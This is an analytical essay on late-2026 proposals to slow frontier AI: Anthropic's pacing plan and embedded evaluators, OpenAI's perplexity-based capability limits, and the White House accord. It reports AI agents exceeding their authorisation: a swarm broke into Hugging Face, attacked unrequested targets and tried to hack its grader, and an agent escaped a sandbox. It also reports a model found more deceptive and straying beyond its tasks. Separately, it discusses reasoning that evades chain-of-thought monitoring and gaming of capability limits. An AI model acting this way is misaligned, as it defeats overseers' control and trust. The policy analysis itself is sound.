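More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had already urged the US government, in an open letter in July, to support international work on pacing (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). A few days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026).

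### Two reasons and three steps

Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were doing more of the work of building their successors. This process, recursive self-improvement, could outpace developers' ability to understand and control what they build.

His second reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet by hijacking its computers to form a botnet. He asked every frontier developer to act as if its own agents had caused the incident.

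He also explained why he had seen little value in the 2023 calls for a pause. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models clearly show how alignment can fail, so he thought an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

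1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives outside assessors lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

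Only the first step bound Anthropic, which committed to it immediately without waiting for others. Starting there makes sense, because people can't trust a promise to slow down unless someone can check it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders have usually tested only finished models, shortly before release. By then a misaligned model may already have done harm inside the company, and the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development than such tests take place. Much of the risk also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which testers cannot learn by questioning the model.

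Amodei's competitors responded within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also promised that OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators. None of the three said in these replies how much their company would slow down, or when.

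### Why one company cannot slow the field alone

Suppose Corvane, the invented developer, has a single rival called Tessaly. Each can slow down or race. The illustrative numbers are each company's expected gain in a quarter, in billions of dollars, after allowing for its share of the losses if something goes badly wrong.

| | Tessaly slows | Tessaly races |
|---|---|---|
| **Corvane slows** | Corvane 8, Tessaly 8 | Corvane 2, Tessaly 10 |
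| **Corvane races** | Corvane 10, Tessaly 2 | Corvane 4, Tessaly 4 |

If Tessaly slows, Corvane gets 10 by racing and 8 by slowing. If Tessaly races, Corvane gets 4 by racing and 2 by slowing. Racing pays better in both cases, and Tessaly faces the same choice. Without an agreement, both companies race and get 4 each, although they would get 8 each if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If Corvane slows anyway, out of conscience, it earns less and Tessaly still advances the frontier at its own pace.

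Now suppose both companies sign a contract with a $5 billion fine for racing. If the other company slows, a company that races gets 10 − 5 = 5, less than the 8 it would get by slowing. If the other company races, it gets 4 − 5 = −1 by racing, less than the 2 it would get by slowing. Slowing is now the better choice whatever the other company does, and any fine above $2 billion would have the same effect.

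But the fine only deters cheating if the chance of detection is high enough. With a 20% chance, the expected fine is $1 billion, and racing against a slow rival still pays $9 billion. At 90%, the expected fine is $4.5 billion and racing pays $5.5 billion. The break-even point is a 40% chance of detection, so an agreement with a large fine and no inspectors may achieve nothing.

Inspection can help even without a fine, because the companies face the same choice every quarter. Suppose each promises to slow for as long as the other does. A company that cheats gains an extra $2 billion for every quarter it goes unnoticed, then loses $4 billion for every quarter after its exposure, when both companies race. Cheating therefore loses money if it is detected quickly. But the threat of a renewed race is a weaker deterrent near the end. If one more quarter would give the cheating company a lead that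 nobody could close, there would be no later quarter in which to punish it.

The table may also overstate how much the companies value racing alone. If Corvane's leaders think racing alone is dangerous enough to be worth only 7 to them, they would prefer to slow as long as they expect Tessaly to slow. In that case, an assurance from Tessaly would be useful, and the public statements of 12 September could make a difference. If the original numbers are more accurate, the statements change nothing, because each company would do best by making them and racing anyway.

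### How far democracies can slow

Amodei limited his proposed slowdown to the length of American companies' lead over China. If they slow by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. In November he estimated that the lead was rarely more than six to twelve months.

The American lead leaves little room to slow down. A country that develops AI at half its normal speed, while its rival continues at full speed, loses one month of its lead every two months. A nine-month lead would therefore last 18 months, during which American developers would make nine months' worth of progress. They would gain nine months for safety work but have no lead left. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, which is more than most of the leads in his own range would allow.

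Lifland and colleagues think a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. That would extend the limit somewhat, as would the tighter export controls Amodei wants, if they worked. But Chinese developers publish models that trail the best American products by only about three months, so a slowdown that used up even part of that lead would be brief.

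To go further, the United States would need an agreement with China. ABC News reports the levels of agreement Amodei thought possible, from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; tests of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body; and a "speed limit" on models that improve themselves. He compared the last to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison is a little generous, because inspectors could use satellites to count missile silos but can't yet use them to tell what a data centre is training.

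### Competition law and the government's response

The second step also raises problems under antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to hold back their next models for six months, the agreement would work much like a cartel. Customers would wait longer for better products, and both companies would face less pressure to invest.

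Good intentions might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A judge might treat AI differently, but a company's lawyers would be unlikely to advise it to take that risk.

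Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before working on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. They are right to be wary, since executives who may lawfully discuss how fast to develop models could easily drift into discussing prices. Even without an exemption, any company can slow down by itself, let in evaluators or publish its safety methods.

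They probably can't exchange binding promises to slow down, and judging by the payoff table, those promises seem to matter most. An exemption could be narrow enough to limit the danger. It might cover only limits on training, require officials to attend every meeting, and expire after a year.

ABC News reported that President Trump pushed back against the calls for a slowdown. Later that month his administration secured the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. By November Amodei was focusing on legislation, which would avoid the antitrust problem because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other. Parekh (2026), in a follow-up in *AI* on the politics of the plan, notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The president can still veto the bills they pass.

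### What the evaluators could see

Nolan reported that on the day of the first essay, Amodei promised evaluators the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams and the freedom to publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive such access. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

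The terms are a little weaker than the promise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR may tell readers that Anthropic removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it.

The first big test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March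 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason and fits the purpose of pacing, because a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its speed would help others do the same. But without that evidence, readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

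Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic ruled out, in the public version of its August risk report, that its acceleration had passed a factor of two, but considered this plausible in the private version, which METR read. An outsider with only the public text could not have discovered the difference. METR's stay began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, so the pledge extended an existing relationship more than it created a new one.

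The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) commits each company to an expected investment of at least $1 billion over five years, and admits that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

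In October Anthropic listed independence among the things an evaluator needs, which it takes to include holding no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but much of its income comes from installing AI for clients, and a report that frightened those clients would hurt its business. METR, by contrast, took no payment for its October assessment, only free use of Claude. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government money would be better than its own, and set a target of 15 December for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators.

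OpenAI moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators without enough access, resources or influence over decisions "may not amount to much".

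### The measures of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed five principles for a law that would apply to companies at or near the frontier. He also announced measures that Anthropic would take by itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the first of his two newsletter posts on the plan, lists both. Set side by side, they show how much further Amodei would have the law go:

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
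|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever training or internal use of a frontier model begins, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with a power to block training, internal use or release | Works with outside evaluators, who can block nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier developer | Has begun with METR and Accenture |
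| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build later ones | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed one training run and paused general releases |

Anthropic is delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it might last longer. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards before the latest transfer of over 100 more. Anthropic also confined its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

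The 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". For two weeks after training, Anthropic will not use such a model for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. The rule has two loopholes. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and much research serves both purposes. For example, a better way to find a model's errors makes it both safer and more useful. METR's staff could check how Anthropic handles such cases if the company lets them see the logs.

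Amodei calls these measures experiments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had once promised a pause in firmer words, and the company rewrote it.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that delaying one training run by six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the project's model delays the training run while research continues. The model simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research, and the estimate is the difference between when dangerous capabilities arrive with and without the delay.

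During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can go on testing ideas at a smaller scale and put the successful ones into the January run. Training of the next model starts later but produces a better model, and by this estimate Anthropic makes up more than nine-tenths of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate slightly understates the delay, but even if the true figure were three times as large, it would be little more than a week.

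The waiting period has a larger effect because it slows research itself. Lifland gives separate estimates for AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
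| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5–5 months to automated white-collar work (Lifland) |

During the wait for the newest model, researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Suppose that AI tools double the speed of research every six months. A team whose tools are always 14 days out of date works at about 95% of full speed, and one whose tools are always 60 days out of date works at about 80%. The loss continues for as long as the rule is in force, so a 60-day wait can delay research by more than 60 days.

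These estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is only weak confirmation because they all come from one model of a process that nobody has yet observed. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide ranges. For the longer wait, he generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, but in practice a company could argue that many of its improvements were too small to count.

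Other researchers at the project prefer to limit computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their chips between customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, and that independent auditors confirm the figures. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration by a year. A delay of that length is in the range Amodei said he wanted, but the cap goes far beyond any limit Anthropic has imposed on itself. A company could hardly adopt it alone without falling far behind its competitors.

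### Who should set the pace

Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded to the first essay by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, Sacks wrote, everyone would know that the proposal was "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules for the companies' own benefit.

Anthropic partly met the dare eleven weeks later, when it delayed its training run though no law required it to. Other parts of Amodei's plan also fit poorly with the charge of regulatory capture. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei asks that states be free in most areas to go further than federal law, and that compliance not shield a company from liability. A company that wanted to capture its regulators would usually ask Congress to override stricter state laws and protect it from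 lawsuits. Amodei's rules would also exempt small developers far from the frontier.

The charge still has some force where companies just behind the leader are concerned. Limiting the pace of development tends to preserve the companies' ranking, and in September Anthropic was arguably in front. Its investors do not seem to have considered the measures of 30 November a great sacrifice. Parekh notes that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's price proves little.

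Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself. He observes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was not worried enough to delay its share offering. He argues that bank supervisors can do their work because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, whereas an evaluator at Anthropic has neither advantage. He adds that evaluators who earn much less than Anthropic's engineers will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if Anthropic pays them equally well, they depend on it. He compares this to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the energy company's accounts before Enron collapsed.

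METR's November report counts against the harshest version of this criticism, because METR published an unwelcome finding and told the public how much Anthropic had cut. But Anthropic made the cuts, and it could end METR's access. Amodei now partly shares Karpf's complaint about voluntary evaluators, since the November plan would make them compulsory and let the government block a model. They still differ over who should write the law. Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, and much of Amodei's outline would require other companies to do what Anthropic has already begun.

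### Stopping instead of slowing

Other critics think AI development should stop rather than slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he understood Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, though he thought the only sensible choice was to stop the car. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised his estimate of Amodei's proposal to 85 km/h. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level, in which case the waits would total only 84 days.

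Lifland also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible. He would use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. He would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. It could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and would postpone great benefits, and he believes that careful companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise.

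The disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If it takes a year or two, careful pacing might nearly fit within the American lead. If it takes many years, as Lifland believes, no domestic slowdown can be long enough, and an agreement with China becomes essential, however difficult. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and this seems fair. Some of Anthropic's staff are much gloomier. Nolan quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at the company, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%.

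A full stop faces the problem shown in the payoff table, but between countries instead of companies. Each government would need to know that the other had stopped, and a government that cheated would gain more from a secret project than a company gains from a few months' lead. This is a reason to work on verification now, which both sides of this argument support.

### Testing the "race to the top"

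When critics ask why Anthropic builds frontier AI at all, Amodei answers that the company starts a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure.

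In the table, this would add a reward for slowing. If Corvane gained talent and customers worth more than $2 billion a quarter by being cautious, it would slow even without a fine. The theory is therefore coherent, but whether it works for a given practice depends on how large the reward is.

Embedded evaluators are the most favourable example. Within hours, Altman promised to copy the idea, and OpenAI signed its first agreements nine weeks later. But OpenAI's version was weaker, and admitting a few evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with falling behind. Anthropic's promise to pause development is less encouraging. Other companies copied its framework, but this did not reassure Anthropic enough for it to keep the promise. The mechanism seems to work best for practices that demand little of a company and are easy for a job candidate to describe.

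Mowshowitz suggests that job candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic, which gives other companies an exaggerated idea of how much the practice matters. His main objection is that Anthropic pulls competitors towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade if the best safety on offer is inadequate. Amodei acknowledges the tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

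Going by METR's figures, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as it would have made in two years at its earlier rate. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay Anthropic announced a month later offsets two or three days of that progress. The 14-day wait could offset several weeks if Anthropic keeps to it, and considerably more if its competitors copied it, though they would have to make a real sacrifice to do so.

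## OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable AI becomes

On 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic announced its delayed training run, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it improves, which is the main focus of Anthropic's plan. They want developers to agree on a level of capability at which they would stop and wait for safety research to catch up.

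### What OpenAI proposes

Altman and Brockman want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

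OpenAI thinks such limits would still be needed even if alignment were solved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On this view, a model that behaved well in every test could still be too capable to build, because people might not notice if it began to behave badly.

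Monitoring is a sensible place to start. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers have people or other AI systems check this "chain of thought" for signs of bad behaviour. In November, Brockman warned that stronger models can increasingly do complex work without writing out their reasoning, according to InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім штучному інтелекту* (2026). If so, developers may reach the first threshold soon.

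### What OpenAI leaves open

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen to those that didn't. They also set no date for it. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they do not name a body that could decide this.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a way for them to do so. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. This proposal at least described an institution that might enforce a limit.

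In the same June plan, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set the goal of building an automated AI researcher. They expected AI to do a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They argued that safety researchers need such help to make fast enough progress. However, the same help would also speed up the development of the capabilities that OpenAI now wants to limit.

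### How perplexity works

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", to measure how close a model is to a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability given to the actual next token.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three correct next words. The tester converts each probability into bits by counting how many times 1 must be halved to reach it, which gives 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. This means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely words.

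A lower perplexity means better prediction. If a better model gave the same three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, its average would be 1.33 bits and its perplexity about 2.5. A model that was always certain and always right would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI's chart shows log-perplexity, or loss, which is the average before the final step. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the calculation uses natural logarithms instead of bits, so the first model above would score about 1.39. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to about 2.2, and the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to about 45%.

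That gain, though it sounds modest, accompanied the progress from fluent conversation to expert-level hacking and results on open mathematical problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. If he is right, perplexity measures the source of many abilities.

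### Scores depend on the text and the tokens

A model can have a low perplexity on code and a high one on poetry, so developers can compare scores only if they use the same text. OpenAI used text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. It is unlikely to share that code with Anthropic or Google, so a shared limit would need a new test text that none of the companies had trained on. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) adds that OpenAI's sample was small and that the researcher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement.

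The score also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, with a total uncertainty of 40 bits. One splits it into 20 tokens, so it averages 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into 10 longer tokens, so it averages 4 bits per token and has a perplexity of 16, which wrongly makes it look much weaker. Dividing the total by characters instead of tokens solves the problem, because both models then score 0.4 bits per character.

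A limit also gives developers a reason to make their models look weaker, whereas an ordinary benchmark gives them a reason to train on the answers and raise their scores. Under a perplexity limit, a company could leave material resembling the test text out of its training data, so that its model stays within the limit while improving in other areas. An outside tester could make this harder by changing the text and keeping it secret.

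### Ability that perplexity misses

OpenAI measures perplexity at the end of pre-training, but developers then make the model much more useful with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two models had roughly the same loss after pre-training but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

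Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period. GPT-5.2 had only a slightly better pre-training score than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity, if developers had agreed on one in 2023, would probably have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, but allowed most of the progress OpenAI made by the end of 2025.

| What a developer changes | Effect on ability | Effect on pre-training perplexity |
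|---|---|---|
| More or better pre-training | Rises | Falls |
| Reinforcement learning | Can rise sharply | None |
| Tools, such as a browser or a program that runs code | Rises | None |
| A team of agents instead of one | Can rise | None |
| A tokenizer with longer tokens | Little or none | Usually rises |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked as a swarm. Running a thousand copies of a model leaves its weights, and therefore its perplexity, unchanged, even if the copies can do things together that one could not.

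The opposite problem appeared in 2026, when perplexity changed faster than other measures of ability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's scores for METR and found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Two broader capability indexes showed no such acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens.

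The acceleration may also have a more ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pre-training. When it solved those problems, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a lot of new computing power almost at once. If so, part of the steep fall comes from catching up and will not last.

The explanation matters to anyone setting a limit, because developers would reach a limit 0.04 below the best current score in about three months at the new pace, but in almost two years at the old one.

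### Why use it anyway

Pachocki proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so his proposal does not depend on perplexity capturing everything. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026) reports that he prefers perplexity to standard benchmarks, which he considers open to interpretation and easy to game. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once they all answer nearly every question correctly, whereas developers can still use perplexity to compare models released years apart.

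Perplexity also gives an early warning, because developers can measure it before they use reinforcement learning to bring out a model's abilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that it helps to forecast how strong the model will be after pre-training. Perplexity would also reflect improvements that a limit on computing power would miss, since a company that finds a more efficient way to train can build a stronger model with the same number of chips.

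Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, would rather compare models on several measures at once. He warns that a limit on pre-training would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods, then make a larger jump when the limit rose. Delaying one training run has the same weakness, because research can continue in the meantime.

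Combining the measures solves part of the problem, provided that a developer must stop when it crosses any one limit. A perplexity limit could catch a strong model early, while tests of the finished system, with its tools and in teams, could catch capabilities added by reinforcement learning. If a developer had to stop only after crossing every limit, it could continue by staying within one of them.

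The invented developer Corvane could write such a limit like this:

> We will not begin reinforcement learning on a model that scores below 0.75 on Ashgrove's secret test text until our monitors have caught at least 990 of 1,000 acts of sabotage that Ashgrove has planted in our agents' work. We will apply the same rule to any model that passes Ashgrove's test of automated AI research, whatever its perplexity.

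The best defence of OpenAI's vagueness is that the numbers are arbitrary. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. Altman and Brockman also want to limit how capable models are compared with people, and a score of 0.75 doesn't measure that. A developer would have to choose a cautious number and revise it as evidence came in, but OpenAI could still have proposed one for others to criticise.

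### What OpenAI has held back

OpenAI had interrupted some of its own work before it made the proposal. Altman and Brockman write that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Outsiders can't judge that cost without knowing how long the pause lasted and how much computing power stood idle. Brockman also said that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI told a quarter of the engineers who work on its production systems to stop developing new features for a while and concentrate on safety.

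Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up sales of a finished product, which is much stronger evidence of restraint than a blog post.

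The sacrifice was brief, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 because the model behaved badly, not to limit capability, whereas the November proposal might require a company to withhold a model that behaved well. OpenAI has therefore shown that it will sometimes delay a flawed model, but not yet that it would stop at a capability limit. Its perplexity chart includes an unreleased model that scored better than GPT-6.2.

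Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* describes another change that Altman announced that September. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before any large run of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman said that earlier safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to the dangers of developing them. A safety case could cover much of what perplexity does not measure, but OpenAI judges its own safety cases.

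Publishing the perplexity scores was a smaller sacrifice, and it has already had some effect. Pachocki acknowledged that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and wrote that he was "responding in kind". Outsiders can now follow both companies' progress in pre-training, although they can't compare the two sets of scores directly.

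### Shared limits and movable limits

Altman and Brockman argue that developers need shared standards because a cautious company will otherwise fall behind, as in the payoff table for Corvane and Tessaly. The September pause suggests that companies do lose ground when they are cautious.

Their argument is harder to reconcile with Altman's statement in September that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness" and that companies need not wait for legislation. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI accepts some limits regardless of what its rivals do and asks them to share only the stricter ones, but it has not said which limits it would accept alone. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each company could individually commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular safety milestone. OpenAI could therefore adopt its first limit alone, or promise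 to adopt it once a named competitor did.

Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, dismissed the proposal in a short commentary as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That objection is too strong if it applies to all movable limits. Regulators let new drivers carry passengers or drive at night only after they have gained experience, and these temporary restrictions are real limits because the driver doesn't decide when they end.

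OpenAI has not explained who would decide when its limits end. If each company could raise its own limits by declaring itself confident in its safeguards, Downes would be right. OpenAI also needs to define "human capabilities," because it plans to loosen the limits as these grow. If they include what people can do with the help of AI, each stronger model would make people more capable and so help justify loosening the limits for the next one.

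## The White House accord of September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for standards that every leading developer would share. The closest American attempt so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models, have outsiders check the monitoring and report the results to their boards.

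The accord's name is misleading. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord also covers systems far below the level that OpenAI wants to limit. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

### What the companies signed

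Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but did not sign the 2026 accord.

The accord is two pages long, and one of them is for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up for their frontier models:

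1. *Internal controls* monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
2. *An internal team* checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. *An independent external auditor or evaluator* assesses whether the controls are working.
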